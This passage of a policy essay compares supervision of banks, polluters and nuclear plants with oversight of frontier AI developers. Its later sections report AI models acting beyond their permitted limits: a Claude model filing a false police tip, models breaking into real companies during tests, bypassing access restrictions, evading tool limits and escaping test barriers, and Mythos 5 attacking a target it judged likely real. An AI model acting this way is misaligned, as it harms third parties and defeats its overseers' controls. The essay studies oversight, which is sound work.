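| Just below it (75 to 100 percent of the limit) | 73% | 19% |
| Well below it | 20% | 22% |

Across all the pollutants, 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. Many auditors had probably not taken the readings at all. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost about 40,000.

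The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly in the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors. The plants, especially the dirtiest ones, also cut their pollution. The regulator already punished serious violations, and had cut off water or electricity at about a tenth of the plants in the year before the experiment. Better information might have changed much less under a regulator that rarely used its powers.

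This is strong evidence that a checker whom the firm chooses and pays may tell the regulator what the firm wants it to hear. But Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes together, so they cannot say how much each contributed. A new payment system without the rechecks might have achieved little, since a plant could still have bribed its auditor.

The results also apply best where everyone knows what to measure. A second engineer can repeat a pollution reading, but a second auditor might have accepted Lehman's accounting for Repo 105, as Ernst & Young did. At Boeing, nobody had asked employees to report a slow reaction in a simulator.

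Sending more inspectors did far less good than paying auditors differently. In a companion experiment, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues doubled the inspection rate at some plants, choosing the extra visits at random (*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018). Compliance rose only slightly. Using a model based on the experiment, they estimated that inspections the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. Local officials had poor information about individual plants, but they evidently had some idea where to look, which supports giving supervisors discretion.

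### What supervisors knew about Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank held the cash of technology companies and their investors. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and put most of the new deposits into long-term securities. When interest rates rose in 2022, those securities lost value and customers began to withdraw money. Most deposits exceeded the limit on government insurance, so customers had good reason to withdraw them at the first sign of trouble. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss and a plan to raise capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March. California's banking regulator closed the bank that day.

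The Fed, the bank's main federal supervisor, published a review of its own work seven weeks after the bank failed. The review's *Executive Summary* reports that the bank had 31 open findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Twelve were for "immediate attention", including one open since June 2020.

| Date | What supervisors had found | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 to 2022 | Weak management of interest-rate risk, in three yearly examinations | Gave advice, with no formal finding until November 2022 |
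| 2 November 2021 | Basic flaws in planning for large withdrawals | Issued six findings |
| 31 May 2022 | An ineffective board, internal audit and risk programme | Issued three findings |
| From July 2022 | The bank kept failing its own test of whether it could survive withdrawals | Treated the shortfall as "operational" |
| 17 August 2022 | Governance below the required standard | Lowered the bank's rating, for the first time since at least 2017 |
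| 15 November 2022 | Unreliable models of interest-rate risk | Issued one finding and planned another downgrade |
| 14 February 2023 | "Significant safety and soundness risks" | Briefed the Fed's governing board, with the bank as an example |

By the time the bank failed, the Fed had known for 16 months that the bank planned poorly for withdrawals, but had never ordered it to do anything under threat of a penalty. The August downgrade came closest to such an order, because a poor rating can limit a bank's expansion. Staff also spent more than seven months preparing a memorandum of understanding, an informal agreement in which the bank would have promised to improve, but they had not delivered it when the bank closed on 10 March 2023, the date on the draft.

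Closer supervision does seem to have helped the Fed learn of problems sooner. The bank's growth brought it under the large-bank programme in 2021, and the Fed enlarged its team from about 8 people to 20. Of the 31 findings still open at the end, 24 date from after the new team took over that July. This overstates the difference, because the bank had had more time to resolve older findings, but the new team issued the six findings on withdrawals within about four months of taking over.

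Even so, there was some knowledge lag, as supervisors did not see interest rates as a serious danger until late 2022. The bank had broken its own limits on interest-rate risk on and off since 2017, and in April 2022 it changed its model's assumptions to get back under them. The Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General (2023) concluded that examiners should have looked at this risk much more closely. One of the Fed's usual measures also made the bank look safer than it was by counting large uninsured deposits as a stable source of money.

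### Why the Fed did not force changes

The supervisors tended to wait for more proof. Staff told the reviewers of pressure in the preceding years to reduce the burden on banks and meet a higher standard of evidence. No written policy required this. In 2021 the supervisors told the bank to expect a memorandum about its computer systems, then dropped it because they thought policymakers would not support it.

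They also needed agreement from Washington. The San Francisco Fed supervised the bank and could formally change its rating, but in practice it sought the consent of Board staff in Washington. Enforcement against a bank this large required Washington's approval anyway.

The old rating made matters worse. In November 2021 the new team considered the flaws it had found fundamental, but staff questioned whether it was reasonable to change a satisfactory rating the bank had received only that July. The Fed then gave the team six more months, until August 2022, to issue its first rating under the large-bank system.

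The Fed also blamed looser rules. After Congress changed the law in 2018, the Fed raised the threshold for its large-bank programme from $50 billion to $100 billion, which delayed closer supervision of Silicon Valley Bank by at least three years. Scheduled supervision hours at the bank fell by more than 40 percent between 2017 and 2020, partly because of the pandemic. The American Action Forum, a policy group, thought the Fed should have blamed inflation and its own interest-rate increases instead of the 2018 reforms. Higher rates explain much of the bank's losses, but not why supervisors let their own findings go unanswered for so long.

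### Capture, cost and false reassurance

Daily contact could make supervisors sympathetic to the firm, but there is little direct evidence on how often this happens to on-site staff. The bank studies are evidence that contact does not usually do more harm than good, because if it did, the banks that got the most attention should have been the riskiest. Hirtle and colleagues also cite two studies in which banks took more risk after a nearby supervisory office closed. These results are averages, so they do not rule out weak capture, where supervision does some good but less than it could.

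Silicon Valley Bank is a poor example of capture through daily contact. The Fed found no unethical behaviour by its supervisors, and the pressure to go easy on banks came largely from its own leadership. But the Fed was judging its own staff, and the bank's chief executive, Greg Becker, sat on the board of the San Francisco Fed. The ABA Banking Journal reported that officials considered removing him after they had discussed a downgrade, but decided this might reveal confidential information and alarm the market. The episode shows that secrecy can make it harder for regulators to keep their distance from a bank, though not that Becker influenced the supervisors.

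Rotating supervisors is the usual remedy for capture, but the regulator loses knowledge when they move on. The NRC was weighing expertise against objectivity in the 1990s, when its commissioners asked for data on how long inspectors had served (Callan (1997), in *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity*). At Silicon Valley Bank, the change of supervisory team in 2021 brought in people without old loyalties, but they needed considerable time to make their first assessments, and the bank kept growing in the meantime.

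Outside review is another possible remedy, but it did not work at the Fed. Board staff in Washington graded the San Francisco Fed's supervision of large and regional banks "Effective" or better every year from 2019 to 2022. In 2022 they praised the "superior ability" of the team supervising Silicon Valley Bank. The same staff helped decide banks' ratings, so they were partly reviewing their own work. A reviewer who had not helped make the original decisions might have been more critical.

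Close supervision is expensive per firm, so governments reserve it for a few. Placing two inspectors at each of the 54 American nuclear plants takes only 108 people, and regulated firms often pay for their supervisors through fees. Close supervision may also hold back firms' business. Hirtle and colleagues found no loss of growth or profit at the closely watched banks, but most of the earlier research they cite linked tougher standards to slower or more cautious lending.

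Having officials on site can also reassure people more than it should. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, discovered that corrosion had eaten deep into the reactor's lid, although the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had stationed inspectors at every plant for two decades. The NRC now reviews its inspectors' experience, turnover and staffing levels every year, partly because of what it learned at Davis-Besse. Officials can reassure themselves too, as the Fed did when it carried over Silicon Valley Bank's satisfactory rating. These cases are a reason not to expect too much of on-site staff, but removing them would leave the regulator with the firm's reports and even less chance of noticing what those reports leave out.

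### Less supervision since 2025

The Fed has since narrowed its supervision. In November 2025 it told examiners, in published principles, to concentrate on material financial risks and spend less time on a bank's procedures and paperwork. It also planned to cut its supervision staff in Washington by about 30 percent by the end of 2026. Michelle Bowman, the vice chair for supervision, argued that examiners had let minor matters distract them from serious ones. Michael Barr, who held the post when Silicon Valley Bank failed, warned that the changes would make it harder to step in early.

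The 31 findings at Silicon Valley Bank partly support Bowman's argument. About a dozen concerned computer systems and data security, which had little to do with the failure, and only one concerned interest-rate risk. But six concerned planning for withdrawals, so examiners had found one of the right problems in good time. They lacked the confidence to act without more proof. If they must now show that a risk is material before they press a bank to fix it, they may wait even longer.

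The NRC has also voted to let plant managers and staff run the exercises that test security against terrorists, while its own inspectors watch. The nuclear industry's trade association had pushed for years for plants to inspect themselves. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* compares the new exercises to professional wrestling. The change does not affect the resident inspectors, and having inspectors present is better than relying on a written report. But the Gujarat auditors show how unreliable a test can become when the firm has that much control over it.

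## Which of these delays arise between AI developers and governments?

Most causes of the earlier delays also exist in some form at frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Sometimes, though, nobody inside these companies has noticed the danger, a problem that mattered less at Boeing, Lehman and Credit Suisse. In the best-documented incidents of 2026, the developer Anthropic took months to discover what its Claude models had done on the internet, about seven months in one case. It then told outsiders within days or weeks.

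Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and both chose what to publish. It can show that a kind of delay happens, but not how often, and it is weak evidence about developers that publish less.

| Cause of delay in the earlier cases | At frontier AI developers in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| The danger grew after someone accepted it | Likely, because models and their tools change quickly |
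| Reporting categories left it out | Present |
| Agencies or units each knew only a part | Present |
| The firm paid the checker | Present, and developers do much of the checking themselves |
| The regulator received only what it asked for | Partly, though developers have volunteered a good deal |
| Repeated breaches came to seem normal | Possible, with evidence on both sides |
| The firm deceived | Not shown in the 2026 incidents |
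| The regulator knew and waited | Unclear |

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was running an automated test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 made up tasks for randomly selected web pages and carried them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The model filled in the tip form, claiming it might have information and had seen someone who matched the description, although the site gave no description of the killer. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it had not ruled out forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

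The police website marked the tip as spam, and no detective saw it. Anthropic learned of the tip on 28 September, according to Landymore (2026) in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*. It told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News (2026) in *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, or on 8 October, according to Landymore. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

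Detection took far longer than reporting. If CBS News has the right date, 81 days passed between the tip and the notice to the police, and nobody at Anthropic knew for the first 72. The knowledge lag, counted from Anthropic's discovery, was nine days. A law requiring developers to report faster could have saved at most those nine days, while better monitoring could have saved most of the other 72.

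The police had the tip from 18 July, before Anthropic knew about it, but nothing in it revealed that a machine had written it. The case shows how a government database can hold a record of a problem without officials recognising it. It is not an example of a regulator learning late, because the police were the injured party; they investigate murders and have no authority over how Anthropic tests its models.

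Anthropic published the case on 9 October along with several others. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms, bypassing restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and using link shorteners to evade limits on a web-fetching tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House on those cases and notified each agency, but did not say when it gave the briefing.

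The company judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact. This seems right for a tip that went straight to a spam folder. Outsiders mostly cannot check this judgment for the other cases, because the company withheld the organisations' names and many details, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

### Break-ins that the developer missed

More serious incidents had come to light in July. After OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked another company, Anthropic searched the records of more than 141,000 of its own test runs and found that its models had broken into three real organisations, PBS reported.

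The models had been doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a fictional computer and retrieves a secret value. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which ran the exercises with it, had left the models connected to the internet, so they treated real systems as part of the exercise. They used simple methods such as guessing weak passwords, according to Virtualization Review (2026). In one incident, Claude released a software package that 15 real systems installed within about an hour, which gave it a security company's credentials. In another, a model scanned roughly 9,000 targets before breaking into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the system was not part of the exercise. None of the victims noticed anything until Anthropic told them, according to Fortune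 (2026).

The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, but nobody looked for them until July. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, identified all three incidents the next day and published them on 30 July.

The automated search Anthropic had used to pick out the relevant runs missed a set that also had internet access. Staff found these in August while gathering records for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They contained a fourth break-in, from January, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much wider search that followed, which covered about 481 million records. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

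Several Boeing employees knew about the alarming simulator test, whereas the evidence at Anthropic existed for months in files that nobody had read. A government official with full access to those 481 million records would probably have needed an AI model to read them too.

If Anthropic "knew" as soon as its computers stored the records, then a company that stores everything would know everything, and the term would be useless. Measuring the delay from when a person recognises the danger also has a drawback, because it favours a developer that never looks. Anthropic launched its review only after a competitor's disclosure. When a developer has reported nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether it had no such incidents or did not search for them.

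### Who tests the models?

Developers test their own models and write the reports on whether those models are safe. In a pilot risk report on its most capable models from summer 2025, Anthropic argued that they did not pose a significant risk of sabotage, which it defined as autonomous actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Its own employees wrote the argument, and the company wanted to keep using the models. Boeing's authorised representatives had the same conflict of interest, but the FAA could reject their work. In the United States, a developer does not need any agency to accept its risk report before it uses or releases a model.

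This arrangement could hide a lot, as it did at the Gujarat factories that chose and paid their own pollution auditors. But developers that write their own reports sometimes disclose their own failings. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published at the end of August 2026, that its models had exploited various faults in the barriers around its test environments, though none of these had led to a break-in elsewhere. OpenAI disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by its models in September, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

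Governments have also done some testing themselves. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag exercise with internet access deliberately switched on and the usual safeguards against hacking switched off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. The institute published its findings on 4 August. Anthropic's detailed study, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), appeared on 23 October.

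In this case a government body observed the conduct directly, without waiting for the developer to report it. The institute can publish its findings and warn ministers, but it is not a regulator and cannot order a company to change or withdraw a model. It also depends on developers for early access to their models. Its own test caused the incident, so officials who test models directly take on some of the risk.

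### Models that stay inside the company

Developers often use a model inside the company (internal deployment) before they release it, and sometimes they never release it. Defense One (2026) reported that one of the models behind the July break-ins was an internal research model that Anthropic did not plan to release. Outside researchers and customers cannot test such a model, so they can't discover its faults.

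Developers have also become slower to release their strongest models. Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos in early April 2026 but restricted access because the model was exceptionally good at finding security flaws in software. It shared the model with about 50 vetted organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, according to iAfrica. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that OpenAI has likewise released models to selected partners first or slowed their release. This caution gives defenders time to fix flaws, but it also lengthens the period in which only the developer and its chosen partners can find out what a model does.

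Three sets of rules now cover internal use, none of them in much depth:

- California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models.
- New York's RAISE Act, which is due to take effect in 2027, contains a similar duty, because amendments brought it close to the Californian law.
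- The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. Developers that sign it report to the European Commission's AI Office on each of their most capable models, including how they use the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models.

The European report is due when a developer puts a model on the EU market, so a model kept inside the company may never need one. The American laws cover such models, but officials receive only a summary of the developer's own assessment. If the developer has not thought of a danger, the summary will leave it out. Lehman's stress tests had a similar gap, though the SEC knew about it.

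### What counts as reportable?

SB 53 treats a risk as catastrophic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It requires reports of certain safety incidents, but most of these involve death or injury, or evidence that a catastrophe has become more likely. The false tip to the police falls far short of these thresholds, and the four break-ins, which injured nobody, probably fall short too. A state official who relied on these definitions might never have heard about any of these incidents from the developer.

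High thresholds have a good justification, because an agency that demanded a report every time a model filled in the wrong form could receive more than it could read, as the FDA may have with medical devices. But minor incidents can be the best early evidence of a serious danger. The break-ins did little damage, but they showed that models would attack real companies when somebody had set up a test incorrectly.

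It can also be hard to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards against helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Claude 4 You*, a blog post by thezvi about the model's safety, quotes the company's explanation that this was a precaution, because it had not determined whether the model was capable enough to require those safeguards under its own policy. Another developer could have honestly reached the same uncertain result and decided to wait. A legal duty to report when a model crosses a threshold would not have bound either developer, because neither would have known whether its model had crossed one.

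### Assessments that go out of date

Developers replace AI models quickly, so an official's knowledge of a model could easily go out of date, as the FAA's knowledge of MCAS did. Anthropic's disclosures between July and October 2026 involved five models: an early version of Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, Mythos 5, Haiku 4.5 and the unnamed research model. The company publishes a risk report every three to six months, so a newer model may be in use before officials have finished reading about the old one.

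A model can also become more dangerous without any change to the model. In the capture-the-flag exercises, Claude's ability to guess passwords was harmless while the computers were fictional. The open internet connection let Claude use the same ability in a real attack. A developer might similarly give an old model new tools, permission to work for longer without supervision, or access to a bank account. An official who had approved the model itself would have no reason to review it again.

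Anthropic does more to keep its assessments current than Boeing did with MCAS. It publishes a new safety document, called a system card, with every model release. But tying assessments to releases misses models that the company uses only internally and older models that are given new tools.

### What the US government learned about cryptography

Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026 that the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are mathematical and have always existed. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer American standards meant to withstand quantum computers.

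The companies told the US government before they told the public, consulted officials on what to disclose and when, and have restricted access to the findings. This is roughly what a regulator would want from a firm that discovers something dangerous, and neither Boeing nor Lehman did anything like it. The companies' conduct is good evidence that developers do not always withhold what they learn from their internal models.

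The companies say that they found the weaknesses "in recent months" and reported them "promptly", but they are withholding the exact dates of discovery, so nobody outside can check how long the government waited. A company could describe a delay of two days or of two months as prompt. The government had the information by 2 December, when it announced the discoveries. The companies may have sound security reasons for withholding the dates, since a timeline could help someone else work out which model and methods they used.

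The disclosure is also an easier case than most. The weaknesses were in other people's mathematics, so reporting them did not mean admitting a mistake. Both companies rely on the same cryptography, and both now plan to switch to the newer standards in the first half of 2027, earlier than they had intended. A developer that found its own model deceiving its staff would have much more to lose by reporting it, perhaps including the right to keep using the model.

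Once the information reached the government, agencies described it differently. On 2 December three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), said there was no immediate and widespread threat. In a separate notice the same day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets.

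The two notices do not strictly contradict each other, because a threat can be significant without being immediate. The problem was milder than at Lehman, where the SEC and the New York Fed each held facts that the other needed. But AI oversight is at least as scattered. In 2026 the White House received Anthropic's briefing on government websites, the National Security Agency dealt with cryptography, California's emergency office was due to receive summaries about internal use, and the UK AI Security Institute tested models. No law makes any one of them responsible for combining what they all learn.

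### Did governments know and wait?

The one clear example of binding action against a developer came in June 2026, when the US government used its export-control powers to bar foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's own staff, from using two of the company's models. These were Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with built-in restrictions. Anthropic responded by shutting off both models for everyone, according to American Banker's *Anthropic shuts down Mythos 5, Fable 5 due to government order*. By October the company was again describing Fable 5 as a model for general release.

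Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent discussed Mythos with Anthropic in April, so at least one senior official had heard about it about two months before the order. If the order was a response to the model's hacking ability, those two months were the action lag, which is shorter than the three months the FAA took to ground the 737 MAX. But the government's letter did not explain its security concern in detail, and officials may have learned something new after April.

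IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reported that the incidents disclosed in October prompted a White House directive for AI firms to secure their systems. The directive may not count as binding action, because it is unclear whether it imposed any legal duty.

The table lists the dates as for the earlier cases, with a row added at the top for when the event took place. A question mark follows each uncertain entry.

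| Point | False tip to police | Break-ins during tests | Mythos's hacking ability | Weaknesses in cryptography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The event itself | 18 July 2026 | January 2026 onwards | No single event | Weaknesses have always existed |
| t1: someone in the firm recognises the danger | 28 September | 24 July for three, August for the fourth | April or earlier | Dates withheld |
| t2: senior managers know | By 9 October (?) | By 30 July for three, by 9 September for the fourth (?) | April or earlier | Dates withheld |
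| t3: a government body holds a record | By 9 October | By 30 July for three, by 9 September for the fourth | April (?) | By 2 December |
| t4: the responsible officials understand | Unknown | Unknown | By June (?) | By 2 December (?) |
| t5: binding action on the developer | October (?) | None known | June | None known |

The row for t4 is mostly guesswork because it is often unclear which officials are responsible. The FAA was plainly responsible for overseeing MCAS, but nobody has a comparable responsibility for a model that sends a false tip during a test in another state.

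### Habit and deception

Repeated incidents could make a developer less alarmed by each new one, as happened at NASA. In October Anthropic described the false tip and similar cases as significantly less severe than the earlier break-ins. That comparison is fair, but a series of fair comparisons can still lower standards. Unlike NASA, which went on launching the shuttle, Anthropic has so far mostly become more cautious. It built a system that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test, paused some training, moved staff to security work and turned off live internet access for all its internal tests until it can confirm that its monitoring works. A better test will be whether Anthropic keeps these measures when they start to slow down its research.

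Nothing in the 2026 disclosures shows that a developer deceived a government, but this is weak reassurance because developers wrote most of them. Stronger evidence of openness is that Anthropic disclosed the July break-ins and the tip to police when it could probably have kept both quiet. The victims did not know about the break-ins, and the police had never connected the tip with an AI model. Anthropic's motives may have been mixed, since OpenAI had just disclosed an incident of its own, which made silence riskier for a competitor with similar problems.

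### Do the comparisons with Boeing and banks hold?

Peter Wills draws on bank supervision in his case for supervising AI developers, and Anthropic has likened the outside assessors it admitted in October 2026 to resident bank examiners. Banks and AI developers both make fast-changing, technical decisions that outsiders can't follow from public documents, and a failure at either could hurt many people who never dealt with the firm. The comparison with Boeing is strongest on testing, because in both industries the company does much of the safety work itself, has most of the expertise and has a commercial reason to finish quickly.

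Others doubt that lessons from inside the firm carry over. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that whether a model is safe depends heavily on who uses it and for what. The FAA can assess whether an airliner does its defined job safely, but a general-purpose model has no such job, so its developer may be unable to foresee the harm that a customer causes with it. If they are right, an official inside the company would often be looking in the wrong place. Their argument is weaker for the 2026 incidents, most of which occurred while the developer, its testing partner or a government institute was running the model, with no outside user involved.

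Howell's point that companies are still discovering what their systems can do fits those incidents much better. This also limits what a government can gain from better access. If Anthropic's staff did not know about the January break-in until August, a supervisor who interviewed them in May would not have heard about it. But the supervisor could have asked how often the company searched its test records for unexpected internet access. The answer would have revealed the gap in its checks months earlier, even if nobody yet knew about the break-in.

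A deeper difference is that AI has no agreed measure of danger. The FAA could compare a pilot's reaction with a four-second guideline, and Credit Suisse could compare Archegos's exposure with a dollar limit. An AI developer often has to decide both what to measure and what the result means. After the break-ins, Anthropic altered the record of one incident to make it clearer to Mythos 5 that the target was real. The model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still attacked. Anthropic called this misaligned, meaning contrary to how it wants the model to behave, but thought it unlikely in ordinary use because the model had been following instructions to attack. Someone else could see the same result as a reason to stop using the model, and there is no accepted standard for deciding which interpretation is right.

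A number alone does not settle such disputes, though. The SEC's monitors gave little weight to Lehman's net leverage, even though it was precise to one decimal place. An agreed measure would help AI regulators mainly by making it harder for a developer to change the standard after a bad result, as Credit Suisse did when it switched to a milder crash scenario.

Every delay does more harm when products are replaced quickly. Boeing expected to sell the MAX for years, so the FAA could still ground it and require new software after a knowledge lag of two and a half years. With a lag that long, an AI developer might replace a model before officials understood its danger, perhaps with a stronger model that had the same fault.

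Many governments also have no regulator that can license a model, so they lack the FAA's strongest tool. A firm that needs a certificate has a reason to answer questions before it starts selling. Where no certificate is required, officials must find some other power later, as the US government did with export controls in June. The export order worked quickly, but its rule about foreigners led the company to cut off its American customers as well.

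Two differences make the task easier than it was for the SEC. There are few frontier AI developers, so a government could follow each one closely, whereas the SEC has to watch thousands of listed companies. Some developers also publish findings that embarrass them, which Lehman never did, and these disclosures have already given governments information that no law required. But the developers can stop at any time, and in the case of the cryptographic weaknesses they withheld the dates an official would need to measure the delay.

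## What would let governments learn sooner what AI developers know?

Officials with a legal right to question staff and read internal records could probably shorten the delays more than any other remedy, because they could learn of a danger early and order the company to deal with it. Since the second half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have let outside evaluators work inside their companies, but this is a weaker measure because the evaluators cannot order changes and their findings reach governments mostly through published reports.

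### Officials with the power to ask

In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills treats supervision as a last resort, for cases where it can achieve a goal that matters more than the risk of giving officials so much discretion. Wills thinks frontier AI development is such a case, because no other approach can keep the benefits of AI while avoiding its dangers.

Useful material for a supervisor of an AI developer would include records of what models did in tests, the reasoning that models write out before they answer, and versions of a model not trained to refuse harmful requests. Wills would also let supervisors prohibit, delay, change or reverse a model's release.

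Access alone is not enough. The officials overseeing Lehman had plenty of it but never asked about off-balance-sheet deals. Supporters of dedicated, continuous supervision argue that a team watching one company for years learns how it works and what its staff tend to leave out, so it asks better questions. The team would normally start by checking whether the company's own process for finding risks works. If an answer looked wrong, the team could repeat a safety test that had a surprising result.

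Continuous supervision would also cover the periods between releases, when a company trains a model or uses it internally. The supervisors would not have to work in the company's offices, and British bank regulators mostly don't work in the banks they oversee.

Cost is a fairly weak objection. Perhaps three to six American companies work at the frontier, so assigning each a team of 20, the size the Federal Reserve uses for its largest banks, would take 60 to 120 people. The companies could pay for them through fees. Recruiting them would be harder, because the developers want the same experts and can pay them more.

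Regulatory capture is a more serious worry. The evidence from banks suggests that close contact does more good than harm on average, but a bank regulator can rotate its staff among many institutions. An expert on frontier models has only a handful of companies to supervise, and the same companies to work for afterwards. Employees who wanted to keep a secret from the supervisors could also talk in person.

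Supporters of supervision say the lack of an agreed measure of danger for AI strengthens their case, because officials cannot write fixed rules about something they don't know how to measure. This is a persuasive argument that supervision would help officials learn of dangers, but less so that it would lead them to act, because the supervisors of Silicon Valley Bank had figures and still waited for more proof. Without an agreed measure, an AI supervisor would have even less evidence to cite when a company disagreed.

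The European Commission's AI Office comes closest to Wills's proposal. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed it to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models, restrict their sale and fine the companies. But the act does not require a permanent team for each developer, so the office could still learn of dangers late if it doesn't know when to use these powers.

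### How much can an outside audit establish?

Companies can also admit evaluators who work for neither them nor the state. Until recently, most such evaluators tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants to evaluate models from inside the companies, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the incident supports it.

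Audits differ greatly in how much they take on trust. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make the difference visible:

| Level | What the auditors rely on | Feasible in January 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely what the company tells them, mostly about one system | Yes, at the best of current practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer company statements, covering the company as a whole | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
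| AAL-3 | Still fewer assumptions | Not yet |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence of their own to rule out serious deception by the company | Not yet |

Only the top level would rule out a company lying to its auditors, as Archegos lied to its banks. At the lower levels, an honest auditor could still repeat a developer's mistakes or lies.

Under the proposal, each finding in an assessment would list the assumptions it depends on and would lapse automatically when one of them stopped being true. If the FAA's description of MCAS had worked this way, it would have lapsed in March 2016, when Boeing extended the system to low speeds. This works only if somebody tells the auditor about the change or software detects it.

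Brundage and colleagues also want a public body to check the auditors, and suggest that auditors give full reports to boards and executives and, in some cases, to regulators. The paper's many contributors include staff of Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, three of the four organisations that OpenAI admitted ten months later. These staff know the practical problems well, but their employers would benefit from more demand for audits.

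### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the aim as closing the gap between what evaluators understand about a company's systems and what the company understands. A similar gap between firms and their regulators was behind all the earlier cases, although here evaluators would catch up rather than regulators.

Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company equipment and access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. It cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions within categories it set in advance, and it decides whether a passage falls into one of them (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Under much tighter earlier terms, METR's staff saw only the internal version of Anthropic's August risk report when they reviewed one part of it. Anthropic could also block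 publication or redact anything it liked, though it redacted nothing (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

The first study with deeper access examined how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working on it between 12 August and 29 October and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's staff concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks at around twice the earlier rate, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

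METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that this time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The deeper access produced a report with far more missing, because an evaluator who sees more secrets has more to leave out. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a good reason to keep evidence from competitors, but it does not justify keeping it from a government agency that can protect secrets.

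The access did reveal something new. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it put its central estimate just below a factor of two and said that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

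An official who relied on public documents could have learned of this second opinion on 5 November, almost four months after the date it concerned but only a week after METR finished its work at the company. Without METR, the official might never have learned of it, because the doubt was in a document that Anthropic had not published in full.

### Four evaluators at OpenAI

On 12 September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". The agreements that followed in November give considerably less. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will study whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behaviour, but its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the lab's access is not comparable to an employee's.

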